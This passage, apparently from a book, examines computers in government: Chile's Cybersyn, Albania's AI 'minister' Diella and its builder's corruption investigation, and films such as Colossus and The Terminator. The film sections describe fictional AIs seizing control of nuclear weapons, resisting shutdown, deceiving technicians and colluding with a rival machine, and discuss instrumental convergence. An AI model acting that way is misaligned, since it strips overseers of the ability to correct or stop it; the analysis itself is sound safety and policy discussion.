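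Beer compared a well-run organisation to a nervous system. The heart beats without instructions from the brain, which receives a signal only when something goes wrong. In his model, the operating units (here, factories) form the lowest of five levels. The second level keeps the units from interfering with each other, the third manages them as a whole, and the fourth monitors the outside world and plans ahead. The fifth sets the organisation's purpose. Each level should handle the problems it can and pass only the rest upwards.

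The project needed Allende's support, and Medina describes ten days of frantic work by Beer and a small Chilean team before Beer met him. Beer later recalled explaining the model to the president from the bottom up. He was about to say that the fifth level was Allende when Allende said that it was the people. Allende also wanted the system to decentralise power and give workers a part in it. These aims were sincere, but the design gave the people no obvious way to set the objective. Beer sketched one, a dial in each home that viewers could turn to show how content they were with what they saw on television, but no national network of dials ever existed.

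The factories' connection to Santiago was cheap and old-fashioned. The previous government had bought several hundred telex machines, which send typed messages over a network, and the team found them unused. Each day, factories would send in a handful of figures, such as output, raw materials and absenteeism, and clerks would enter them into a mainframe computer, one of very few in Chile.

Beer wanted the figures as ratios so that people could compare a cannery with a cement works. He used three quantities:

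- actuality, which is what a plant produces now;
- capability, which is what it could produce now with the equipment it has;
- potentiality, which is what it could produce if someone invested in it and removed the obstacles.

Dividing actuality by capability gives "productivity", and dividing capability by potentiality gives "latency". Their product is "performance", or actuality divided by potentiality. Suppose a cannery fills 60 tonnes a day (actuality), could fill 80 (capability), and could fill 100 with a new boiler (potentiality). Its productivity is 0.75, its latency is 0.8 and its performance is 0.6. The computer can do the division, but somebody has to decide what the plant's capability is, and that person sets part of the objective. A manager who says 65 tonnes instead of 80 makes the plant look much more productive.

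The statistical software, Cyberstride, looked for changes that mattered. If the cannery reports 45 tonnes one day, the drop may be ordinary variation, a one-off event such as a power cut, a lasting fall to a new level, or the start of a steady decline. Cyberstride used a Bayesian method to weigh these four explanations. It multiplied the probability of each explanation before the new figure arrived by the probability of seeing that figure if the explanation were true, then rescaled the results to add up to one. A single low figure isn't enough to distinguish a power cut from a lasting fall, but a second day at 45 tonnes makes the power cut much less likely.

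The team also worked on an economic simulator, which remained experimental, and built a hexagonal operations room. Its seven chairs had buttons in the armrests for calling up charts on the walls. The room looked futuristic, but many of the charts were slides that designers had drawn by hand.

### How much the factories decided

When Cyberstride detected a problem, the alert went first to the factory. If the factory failed to fix it within an agreed time, the alert went to the committee for that branch of industry, and after a further delay to the state development corporation. Beer thought this rule guaranteed the factories' freedom. Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012) describes the project much less favourably, as one that let "powerful men" direct production, labour and transport using information from the factory floor.

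Both descriptions fit the equipment. The delay protected a factory only as long as the government kept the delay in place, and a programmer could have removed it without changing any telex machines. The state had also appointed the managers who received the alerts. Engineers who came to model a factory dealt mostly with those managers and other technical staff, so workers had less say than Allende had asked for. But a manager who got an alert could at least answer it. Cybersyn monitored factories and reported on them, while people gave the orders, and nothing in the system could make a factory obey.

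Cybersyn faced its hardest test in October 1972, before its operations room was ready. Truck owners who opposed the government went on strike, and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Chile is long and thin and moved much of its food and fuel by road, so the strike could have brought Allende down. Flores and others set up a central command post and used the telex network to learn which roads were open, where supplies were running short and which trucks were still available. The network carried about two thousand messages a day and helped the government keep essential goods moving, though it did not end the strike by itself. Allende brought military officers into his cabinet at the start of November, and a settlement followed.

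The strike showed that the simplest part of Cybersyn, its teleprinter network, was the most useful. People used it to exchange news quickly and decide how to respond, without needing forecasts from Cyberstride. The strike also made the system more centralised. In the emergency, the government wanted to see everything at once and direct trucks by order, and the network worked just as well for this, although it had been designed to leave factories alone.

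### "Chile run by computer"

On 7 January 1973, when Cybersyn's operations room was barely finished, the British newspaper *The Observer* reported on the project under the headline "Chile run by computer". A few months later the system covered, at least partly, about a quarter of the nationalised companies, which earned about half of the nationalised sector's revenue. It did not cover private firms. According to Medina, Chile never fully implemented the system.

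The headline described an unfinished reporting network as a ruling machine. The team had wanted to present Cybersyn in its own words, and Beer was due to lecture on it in Brighton that February. He used the lecture to defend the system, arguing that it would make freedom effective, but his audience had already read the opposite. In Chile an opposition magazine told its readers that the government was controlling them by computer. The designers were partly responsible for this impression. Their windowless room with seven swivel chairs looked like a place from which someone runs a country, and pictures of it were far more striking than a teleprinter or a rule about delays.

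Whether Cybersyn became an instrument of central command would have depended on who estimated the cannery's capability and who could change the time a factory had to answer an alert. Readers who believed the headline would have asked whether a computer should govern Chile, and had less reason to ask about those decisions.

On 11 September 1973, Chile's armed forces attacked the presidential palace. Medina writes in *Project Cybersyn* that Allende was dead by two in the afternoon. The coup ended both his government and Cybersyn, the computer project it had ordered. Cybersyn was easier to abandon than Asimov's Machines would be, because the factories had run without it before and could do so again.

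### The appointment of Diella

Albania's experiment began with a more ordinary problem: officials who award public contracts can take bribes. The country ranked 80th of 180 in the corruption index that TheNigeriaLawyer cited in its report on the appointment. The mayor of Tirana, the capital, had spent months in detention awaiting trial on suspicion of corruption over public contracts. A program has no family ties to bidders, and it can in principle apply the same criteria to every bid.

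Diella, whose name means "sun", started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant that helped people use e-Albania, the government's website for documents and services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (2026). On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. According to *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump, its announced duties were to oversee public tenders and assess each submission "independently and objectively".

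Diella's legal status was more modest. The presidential decree that reappointed Rama as prime minister on 12 September also made him responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, in the translation that AI World published. Three days later the president approved a cabinet of 16 people, and Diella was not among them. The German broadcaster DW explained that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person, who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. Rama's Socialists could have tried to amend the constitution, but Manila Bulletin (2025) noted that this needs 93 seats, more than an ordinary majority.

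When parliament voted on the new government on 18 September, Diella addressed members from a screen, appearing as a woman in what looked like traditional costume. An opposition member threw a book at Rama. Sali Berisha, the opposition leader and a former prime minister who faces accusations of corruption, asked, "Who will control Diella?" The decree had already settled part of that question. Start Magazine's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up* reports that Rama called Diella "my daughter" and stressed its loyalty. He was joking about the daughter, and contrasting Diella with officials who favour their relatives. But loyalty to the head of government is an odd qualification for an official who judges the government's contracts.

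The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia doubted the promise for other reasons. He told reporters that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reflect society's biases, so there was no reason to expect one to solve corruption. Channels TV quotes him as adding that assuming a machine has no biases "implies we must submit to the machine". Calvin builds her case on the same assumption. If the Machine can't be wrong, anyone who disputes its answer must be. DW reports that Rama had promised "100% incorruptible" tenders, so a losing bidder who complained would seem to have no grounds.

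### The constitutional case

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike the clause about Diella and a related sentence from the decree appointing the cabinet. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law.

On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority. *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), published by Epoka e Re, reproduces the court's announcement. The court began with a principle that the opposition would probably accept, that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that AI cannot change who is accountable for exercising them. It then explained why it could not review the clauses. It can review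 general rules, but these clauses affected only the prime minister. It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the 39 members were not a party to such a dispute. It can decide whether someone may hold a constitutional office, but Diella did not hold one.

The full reasoning followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as a program without legal capacity, which officials use to process data in procurement. The rules on choosing ministers don't apply to it, and it has no ministry in the legal sense. Two judges dissented and would have struck out the clauses as unconstitutional.

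The government therefore kept its decrees because its virtual minister is not legally a minister. This is probably better for accountability, since Rama cannot blame decisions on a minister with no legal status. The court's principle that a tool does not replace an official's powers has a practical limit, because an official who signs whatever the tool recommends has given up those powers without any decree. Asimov's Ching, for example, still holds his post when he admits that the Machine does all the work.

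The program's role in an actual tender therefore matters more than its title. "Assessing each submission" and "processing data" could mean anything from checking that a bidder has attached the right certificates to choosing the winner. On the court's reasoning, a losing firm should bring its complaint against the officials responsible for the tender. To make a serious case, it would need to know what output the program gave them, what data it used and whether they ever departed from its advice. It would also need a record that the program's operator could not alter, which Villafranca lacked.

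### The investigation of AKSHI

The need for such a record became clearer when anti-corruption prosecutors began investigating AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. By mid-2026 its director and deputy director were under house arrest, according to Start Magazine, which cites the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*. Investigators suspect that people used pressure, threats and illegal tricks to keep competitors out of tenders and steer contracts to favoured companies. Several million euros are under scrutiny. The findings of a separate inquiry by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, an international network of journalists, include alleged cooperation with a criminal group, as 24 Orë reported in Albania.

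The case was still growing in November. Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026) reports that a former head of the state intelligence service faces new charges of corruption and money laundering. Investigators have traced two payments of €250,000 each to a German business allegedly connected to the former chief's family. The payments came from companies linked to a figure in the case. Investigators suspect the money was a bribe for information and support, but are still trying to establish its source and purpose.

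These allegations concern AKSHI's contracts and the people around them. They do not show that anyone tampered with Diella or that it favoured a bidder. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes further, calling the virtual minister a smokescreen for a scheme to divert funds. Proving that would require evidence of why the government created Diella, and a suspect agency could still have built a sound program. Rama has defended AKSHI's record, saying online services ended the queues at government offices and cut costs for families and businesses.

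Even so, the investigation undermines the original argument for Diella, which was that a program cannot take a bribe. The people who write its instructions, choose its data and run its servers can still take one. A single change to the scoring may affect every tender, so someone who wanted to favour a company would not need to bribe the official handling each one. Taking officials out of the decision also removes possible witnesses, and it moves the opportunity for corruption to AKSHI, where fewer outsiders are likely to look. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. In Albania, the people in charge in practice include the agency's technicians and contractors as well as the prime minister.

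Prime Minister Rama could easily withdraw Diella, since Albania awarded contracts without it for decades. The opposition can't, because it has lost in court and the Socialists, who have won four elections in a row, have a secure majority in parliament. Diella will therefore last as long as Rama finds it useful, even though it is supposed to keep his government honest.

The actress Anila Bisha, who lent her face and voice to the assistant on e-Albania, says the government had no permission to turn them into a minister. She has sued the cabinet, AKSHI, Rama and a private company that helped produce the avatar, DW reports, and wants €1 million in damages. The government denies her claims. If she wins, Diella may need a new face and voice, but the software that handles tenders could keep running without them.

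## Colossus, Skynet and what films about AI leave out

Albania's prime minister can withdraw Diella at any time, but in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American president deliberately gives up that power over a computer that commands the country's nuclear missiles. Joseph Sargent directed the film from a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones. The film is much less famous than *The Terminator* (1984), in which Skynet tries to exterminate humanity, but it is more useful for thinking about control because it shows how people lose control one decision at a time.

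### How Colossus takes power

Charles Forbin, a computer scientist, builds Colossus to run America's nuclear defences without human emotion. It fills caverns beneath the Rocky Mountains and monitors the world's communications through more than 100,000 sensors and other devices. Once Forbin switches it on and seals the site, nobody can get in, cut the power or call off a launch, and the president presents this to the world as the machine's great merit. Chris Noessel, a designer who reviews the technology in science fiction, points out in Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* that Colossus can launch the missiles but people still have to aim them.

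Colossus soon reports that another machine like it exists. The Soviet Union has built Guardian to do the same job. Colossus requests a link to it, and the president agrees. The machines start with multiplication tables, reach calculus in less than an hour, and then develop a language that nobody else can read. Both governments worry about their secrets and agree to cut the link.

Colossus demands the link back, the leaders refuse, and each machine fires a missile at the other's country. The governments give in. Colossus intercepts the missile heading for the United States, but Soviet technicians fail to reconnect Guardian in time to save an oil complex and the people there.

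From then on the machines act together. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes them as ending up in charge "as a single entity", while the online film essay *Colossus* says the American computer destroys the Soviet one. In both accounts, humanity ends up with one ruler. It keeps Forbin captive and watches him through cameras that people install on its instructions. When programmers try to overload it, it has them shot. Technicians secretly disable warheads while servicing the missiles, and the machine lets them think the plan is working until it blows up two missiles in their silos. In a final broadcast it calls itself World Control and promises peace. Forbin vows to resist, though he has no means of doing so.

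The consequences of refusing Colossus get worse at each step. Leaving a way into its site would have had almost no downside. Refusing to link it to Guardian would have meant knowing less about Guardian. Cutting the link leads to the destruction of an oil complex, and by the end any disobedience may lead to the destruction of a city. The best time to object was at the opening ceremony, even though Colossus had done nothing wrong yet and an objector would have looked foolish.

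### Skynet's missing history

*The Terminator* begins after the takeover. A soldier from 2029 explains in a few sentences that the military trusted its defence computers to run everything, and that the computers became intelligent and decided in a microsecond to exterminate everyone. Most of the film is a chase in which a robot assassin hunts Sarah Connor because her future son will lead the human resistance. *Terminator 2* (1991) briefly adds that Skynet's operators panicked and tried to switch it off when it became self-aware, so it fired missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack would kill its enemies at home.

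The University of Adelaide's *The rise of the machines* (2023) connects films like this one with Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics. That law requires a robot to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with keeping humans safe or obeying their orders, whereas Skynet protects itself without either limit.

In Sci-fi Interfaces' *Report Card*, Noessel argues that *Colossus* is the better introduction to a war between people and machines because viewers learn why the machine kills. It is carrying out the task its makers gave it, which was to prevent war. This matters for policy because officials can check who wrote a machine's task and what it would permit before they switch the machine on. Short of refusing to build computers, they can do little about a warning that one may suddenly wake up and hate them.

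Skynet is nevertheless the name people remember. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Scientific American that the press put a Terminator into every article about the institute's early work on the dangers of AI. The Terminator is only a soldier for Skynet, and the computer that holds the power hardly appears in the 1984 film.

### A fixed goal and power that nobody can take back

Noessel finds nearly all of the plot of *Colossus* believable once the audience accepts a machine this capable. His one major objection is that scientists and engineers would not make the machine impossible to unplug.

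Nuclear strategy offers a reason to build a machine that nobody can call off. A threat to retaliate deters an enemy only if the enemy believes it, and a president who might hesitate makes it less believable. Such a machine removes that doubt. Stanley Kubrick had already based the plot of *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) on this reasoning, with a Soviet device that destroys the world automatically. A sealed site also protects the machine from saboteurs. So the feature that makes Colossus a good deterrent also makes it impossible to correct, and people who care mostly about deterrence could knowingly choose such a machine.

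That choice removes people who might notice a mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Noessel counts Petrov among the reasons humanity survived the Cold War, along with public education and long years of statesmanship. The arrangement in the film leaves no officer in a position to doubt the computer.

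Colossus's goal of preventing war sounds excellent. Noessel estimates that war has killed between 150 million and 1 billion people throughout history, and observes that a machine that thinks in numbers would trade a million lives to prevent another such total. He even complains that nobody in the film admits the machine's plan is working. But this calculation ignores negotiation. If people could avoid nuclear war by negotiating, as they have so far, the million deaths would achieve very little. A machine might make this mistake without any ill intent. A working off switch would let people stop it after one terrible mistake, before the mistake became permanent policy.

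Colossus does not need to hate anyone to be dangerous. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that systems with very different goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. A machine whose goal is peace and a machine whose goal is paper clips can both do more with better hardware, more resources and no interference. This argument does not depend on the film, which counts in its favor, but Colossus does illustrate it. Noessel notes that Colossus improves its reasoning and equipment, seizes weapons and kills people to control the rest. Forbin's team did nothing to prevent any of this.

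The alliance between the machines is also more plausible than it looks. Each government assumes that its computer will share its enmities, but both computers have the job of preventing war, and their owners are the people most likely to start one. Asimov's four Machines agreed because they shared a design and a law. Colossus and Guardian were built in secret by hostile states, and they still find that they have more in common with each other than with the people they serve. Anyone who plans to use one AI system to check another should therefore ask what the two would gain by cooperating, because having different owners isn't enough to prevent it. The film isn't evidence of how often real systems would cooperate, since the writers decided that these two would.

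### One machine and one switch

The weakest part of the film *Colossus* is its portrayal of the government. The essay *Colossus* calls the president "bizarrely complacent" and finds it strange that nobody questions whether to trust the scientists, even after the executions begin. Noessel similarly complains that, at the height of the Cold War, neither the military nor the computer scientists seem to have considered what could go wrong. He thinks a few lines of dialogue would have fixed this. For example, someone could have reached for a playbook, and Forbin could have replied that the machine was now much cleverer than the playbook.

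That would repair the plot, but the story would still leave out most of the government. A real transfer of the arsenal would need money from Congress and the cooperation of several armed services that guard their responsibilities jealously. Allies with American missiles on their soil would want a say. Some of these people would be slow or wrong, and a determined president might get past them all. Still, their objections would give the public some warning, and someone might insist on a trial period.

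Forbin gives the machine everything in one ceremony, so there is one moment at which to stop. This is misleading too, because organisations usually hand over work in pieces. A ministry might let software sort the files, then recommend decisions, then decide the easy cases, and nobody could later name the day on which officials gave up control. People have many more chances to stop this process than Forbin had, but each chance looks less important than his ceremony.

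Colossus is housed inside a mountain, and One Percent Rule's *The Skynet Fallacy* counts *Colossus* among films in which power is "locatable", with a terminal, a core or a room where the decisions happen. A frontier model in 2026 runs as many copies in many buildings, and various people in companies and governments have the power to halt it. The *Terminator* series eventually abandoned the idea of a central location. In *Terminator 3* (2003), the heroes set out to destroy Skynet's core and discover near the end that it has none, because Skynet is software that has spread through ordinary computers around the world. This is a more useful picture for anyone worried about open-weight models.

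### How typical the two machines are

Researchers who count AI films first have to decide what an AI film is, and their collections differ in size. Andrew Maynard's, from May 2026, has 169 films. Peiro, Loup and Aroles used 113 in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (2025). They searched the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) for films about robots and artificial intelligence and collected 565 pages of synopses. A program called Alceste then grouped short passages by which words tended to occur together. It sorted 73% of the text, or 3,957 passages, into six groups, which the researchers named.

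| Group | Share of classified passages | Typical words | Typical films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | 27.07% | grab, fire, door, shoot | the *Terminator* series |
| Support | 22.11% | ship, fight, escape, rebel | the *Star Wars* series |
| Relationship | 16.81% | human, replica, created | *Ghost in the Shell* |
| Production | 13.95% | tell, know, must, need | *Interstellar* |
| Rule | 11.78% | says, ask, matrix, phone | the *Matrix* series |
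| Institution | 8.28% | computer, system, soviet, president | *Colossus*, *WarGames* |

On this evidence, *Colossus* is unusual, because stories in which AI becomes part of a government take up the smallest share of the text. Stories in which people shoot at AI take up the largest. The researchers also placed the groups on two scales, from individuals to systems and from helping humanity to harming it. *Colossus* belongs with the harmful systems, and *The Terminator* belongs with the harmful individuals because its synopsis mostly describes a single armed robot.

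Skynet rules the world in 2029, but a program that counts words picks up doors, trucks and pistols, so the 8.28% is not the proportion of films with a ruling machine. The percentages also measure passages of text, so films with longer synopses count for more. Series count repeatedly, and the list includes ten *Star Wars* films and six *Terminator* films. It also includes *The Imitation Game*, a drama about Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and *Edward Scissorhands*, about a gentle artificial man with blades for fingers, both of which a stricter definition of AI would probably have excluded.

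*Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) examines nine feature films chosen from those with at least 200,000 votes on IMDb. This rule favours widely seen films, so *Colossus* was unlikely to qualify. In the sample, live-action dystopias tend to be pessimistic about technology. In a second group of films, people and AI come closer to living together, especially where the AI does caring or managerial work and the plot limits violence. Where AI rebels, it tends to be an independent machine with general intelligence, and the film tends to be very violent.

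Nine films can't establish how common a pattern is, but the link between rebellion and independence in them suggests that popular films rarely show an AI system doing serious harm while it obeys its owner. Norbert Wiener thought in 1950 that this was the likelier danger. A film about it would need a human villain, and there may be more of those now. Chow (2026), in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, describes many films about "tech villains", which could harm the industry's AI ambitions or backfire on Hollywood. A villain who runs a company at least raises the question of who owns the machine. But stories about rebellious machines haven't gone away. Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *Cineplexity*, a discussion on the American radio network NPR, call the long line of killer-AI films "more real than ever".

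### The recommendations that never reach the screen

None of these counts shows whether films leave out anything important. That requires comparing the films with a list of what experts think matters. Noessel did this in a series of posts called "Untold AI", which began with Sci-fi Interfaces' *What AI Stories Aren’t We Telling (That We Should Be)?* (2018).

The method had four steps:

1. Collect films and television shows about AI and note the lesson, or "takeaway", that each offers.
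2. Collect manifestos about AI by experts and note what each says people should do.
3. Match the lessons with the recommendations.
4. List whatever is left over on either side.

The survey covered 120 shows going back to 1927. Noessel acknowledged in Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018) that it probably favours works in English, and 103 of the shows came at least partly from the United States. He left out one manifesto, the Juvet Agenda, because he had helped write it.

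Of the experts' recommendations, 22 appeared somewhere on screen and 27 did not, according to the results on Sci-fi Interfaces. Screenwriters had covered the broad fears well. There were stories about giving AI the right goals, about being able to correct or unplug it without retaliation, and about preventing any one group from gaining a monopoly of intelligence. The missing recommendations were mostly about how to do these things. They included:

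- a right for anyone affected by an AI decision to object and ask for human review;
- laws on who is liable when AI does harm;
- methods for evaluating risk, and measurements that show when a system is becoming dangerous;
- several superintelligences that balance one another, so that none has a monopoly.

Every item on that list would have helped in *Colossus*. The Soviet technicians trying to reconnect Guardian need someone who can extend the deadline. Forbin never faces an inquiry. Nobody tests how the machine will respond to a rival before giving it the missiles, or asks whether the rival will oppose it or join it. The film can convince an audience that a monopoly of intelligence is dangerous, but the only way it shows to prevent one is sabotage.

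One person sorted the lessons in this survey, and some of the judgements are debatable. Noessel lists reliability among the missing subjects on the grounds that all the AI on screen is reliable. Yet the crisis in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) starts when the computer HAL wrongly reports that a part is about to fail. The television series *Person of Interest*, which he discusses, also sets two superintelligences against each other, though they fight a war and nobody built them to keep a balance. A second person would probably have reached somewhat different totals, but the general pattern, that screen stories show fears about AI and leave out procedures, would be harder to overturn.

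Noessel found twelve lessons on screen that matched nothing in the manifestos, and he advised storytellers to drop them. Some deserve to be dropped, such as "AI is evil", which was especially common between 1965 and 1985 but by 2018 survived mainly in the *Terminator* series. But he also wrote on Sci-fi Interfaces that people were a long way from worrying about "whether an AI can legally run for office", and seven years later Albania announced Diella, its AI minister. He also treated the copying of AI systems as a secondary concern, although copying is why nobody can recall an open-weight model. Expert manifestos leave things out too, and a story that matched them perfectly in 2018 would have missed some of what came next.

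### Why drama prefers an almighty machine

Noessel attributes the gaps mainly to the practical difficulties of storytelling. Building something properly is slow and repetitive, so films squeeze it into a montage. A story about monitoring is even harder to tell because the writer has to explain both the AI and the monitor without boring the audience. He also describes a cycle in which producers pay for what they think audiences will accept, and audiences learn what to accept from earlier films.

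In *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021), Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, argues that writers start with the drama they want and then invent the AI it requires, such as a robot that could pass for human or an "almighty" system. A machine makes a perfect enemy because the writer can give it whatever powers the plot needs. An ordinary AI system, which might wrongly reject a few thousand loan applications, is harder to use as a hero's opponent.

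Hermann discusses VIKI, the central computer in the film *I, Robot* (2004), which reinterprets the law against harming people much as the Machines do in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict". The filmmakers kept this argument but replaced the Machines' quiet demotions with a war, in which VIKI uses an army of robots to take control.

Hermann argues that machines like Skynet and Colossus are best read as metaphors. They express how helpless a person feels against structures too big to resist, and they draw on the history of dictatorship and colonialism. Hermann wants readers to stop treating them as forecasts, because doing so distracts from the harm that governments and companies already do when they use AI to score, monitor and manipulate people. Hermann borrows the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the habit of forgetting everyone who designs, maintains and supervises a machine.

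*Colossus* shows more of the people who do the machine's work than most films about AI do. They seal the mountain, install the cameras and carry out the executions that the machine orders. As a metaphor, the film is a good study of how a ruler depends on the obedience of many frightened people.

Hermann's case against literal readings is weaker now than in 2021. It relied partly on the claims that machines lack intentions and that stories give them abilities far beyond the real technology. AI systems in 2026 can plan and carry out long pieces of work by themselves, and whether they have intentions in some deeper sense matters little to anyone harmed by the result. The point about drama still holds, because writers would want an almighty machine even if real AI became extremely powerful. The popularity of such machines on screen is therefore almost no evidence about whether one is coming.

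Drama may be more flexible than either writer allows. The television series *Chernobyl* (2019) drew a large audience to a story about a badly designed reactor and ends with a scientist explaining the fault in a courtroom, although it also had the drama of an explosion to start with.

### Films as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the best-known warning against arguing from films. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* traces the phrase in its title to a talk he gave in 2003. His essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) made the phrase familiar. In it, he complained that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

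Yudkowsky argued that people use these films as though they were history, even though hardly anyone believes they are true. For example, someone responds to a proposal for a very clever AI by saying that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened. Yudkowsky caught himself making the same mistake in an argument about brain implants. He indignantly defended a character from a Vernor Vinge novel who had seemed unimpressive, saying that the man had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character was fictional.

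A story also can't express uncertainty. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 45%, but a novelist has to choose what happens, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely. Yudkowsky described this in bits, where one bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. A plot specific enough to need 100 bits is one possibility among 2<sup>100</sup>. Gathering 98 bits leaves four possibilities, so nearly all the evidence is needed just to find the few ideas worth considering. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has taken the idea from a scriptwriter without first gathering that evidence.

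The plot of *Colossus* becomes less probable with each event it requires. Suppose it requires five: a government permanently gives a machine control of its missiles, a rival does the same, the machines make contact, they cooperate, and they use the missiles to rule. If each event has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole plot is one in 32, or about 3%. If each has a one-in-five chance, it is one in 3,125. Nobody knows the real figures, but adding details such as the mountain or the synthetic voice can only lower the result.

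A few years before the essay, Nick Bostrom described a related problem in *Existential Risks* (2002). If films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, he argued, people will overestimate the probability of whatever makes a good story. He called this error "good-story bias". His example was sudden human extinction, with no warning and no successor, which may be much more probable than an invasion that heroes repel but would be less entertaining to watch. He suggested correcting for the bias by giving exciting possibilities less probability and boring ones more. Experiments would be needed to show whether films influence people this way, and Bostrom himself called the psychology of risk a messy field.

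Neither argument implies that AI takeover is less likely because films have depicted it. Bostrom thought that correcting for the bias might raise estimates of the total risk of catastrophe, because people would give more weight to disasters that make dull stories. The scenarios in the same paper include a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and a small group that rules the world through the first superintelligence. He wrote that scenarios in this category "appear to have substantial probability". Yudkowsky wanted people to argue the issue on its merits, regardless of what novelists had depicted, and he warned that anyone who has to begin by refuting *The Terminator* has already lost control of the debate.

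The claim that an AI takeover will happen covers the plot of *Colossus* and every other route to the same result, including routes nobody has thought of. It must therefore be at least as probable as the film's plot, and could be far more so. Showing that no president would seal the computer inside a mountain rules out only one of those routes.

Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, argues that literal readings of fiction are doing damage, and traces the belief that AI threatens humanity's existence to fictional origins. A fictional origin could explain why the belief spread so easily, and it is a good reason to check whether anything else supports it, but it can't show that the belief is false. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one, and the physics did not depend on the novel.

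One way to test an argument about AI that draws on a film is to see how much of it holds up without the film. The fear that a computer will suddenly wake up and decide to kill everyone depends mainly on Skynet. The danger in Colossus does not depend on the film, because a machine with a faulty goal will keep pursuing it if nobody can change the goal or switch the machine off.

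## Two presidents, two films and the policies that followed

Journalists have credited two films with moving American presidents to act on computers. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983 and signed a directive on computer security fifteen months later. Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* in 2023 and signed an executive order on AI that October. The order of events alone is little evidence that the films influenced the policies, because Reagan watched so many films that a few were bound to resemble some later policy. Cannon (1991) reports in *The Reagan Presidency* that he spent 183 weekends at Camp David, the presidential retreat, and usually watched two films each time.

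A film can lead powerful people to spend time on a subject. It can also determine what a policy says, such as who gets new powers and what they must do with them. These effects need separate evidence, because a president alarmed by a film about hackers could sign many different policies.

### Reagan's question

In *WarGames*, a teenager played by Matthew Broderick searches by telephone for unreleased computer games and unwittingly connects to a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. Officials had put the computer in control of the country's nuclear missiles after some silo officers refused to turn their keys in a drill. It treats the boy's war game as real and nearly starts a war. The film shows two dangers, that a stranger can get into a military computer and that a computer can launch missiles.

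Lawrence Lasker, who wrote *WarGames* with Walter Parkes, had known the Reagans since childhood. He recalled in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that he arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan. The president saw the film at Camp David on Saturday 4 June, the day after it opened.

Kaplan describes what followed in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber warfare. On Wednesday 8 June, Reagan met senior officials and sixteen members of Congress to discuss a new missile and arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his index cards, recounted the plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. After memos, working groups and studies, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive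 145 (NSDD-145) on 17 September 1984.

Other accounts differ. Cannon, writing 25 years before Kaplan, puts the meeting two days after the screening and says Reagan marvelled that the boy "had tied into NORAD", but does not mention a question to Vessey. Kaplan's version is probably more reliable because it is based on interviews with participants and papers from the Reagan Library.

What Reagan was asking is less clear. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with him, wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that it weighed on Reagan because he feared an accidental nuclear war, and that it reinforced his views without changing them. After quoting Reagan, Kaplan adds his own question about whether someone could break into the most sensitive computers. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) puts that question inside the quotation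 marks, as if Reagan had asked it. Reagan may have been worried mainly about the computer that launches missiles, while his officials answered a question about the boy who breaks into it.

### Work that was already under way

Vessey could answer within a week because he gave the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's link with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham, who had once worked there, knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications and that other countries could eventually do the same to the United States (Kaplan, 2016, *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*).

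Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, had given this warning sixteen years earlier. In April 1967 he presented a paper on the risks of connecting computers, arguing that anyone who got into one part of a network could reach the rest. The military was about to build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and the project's chief scientist begged his superior not to impose a security requirement. He compared it to telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles.

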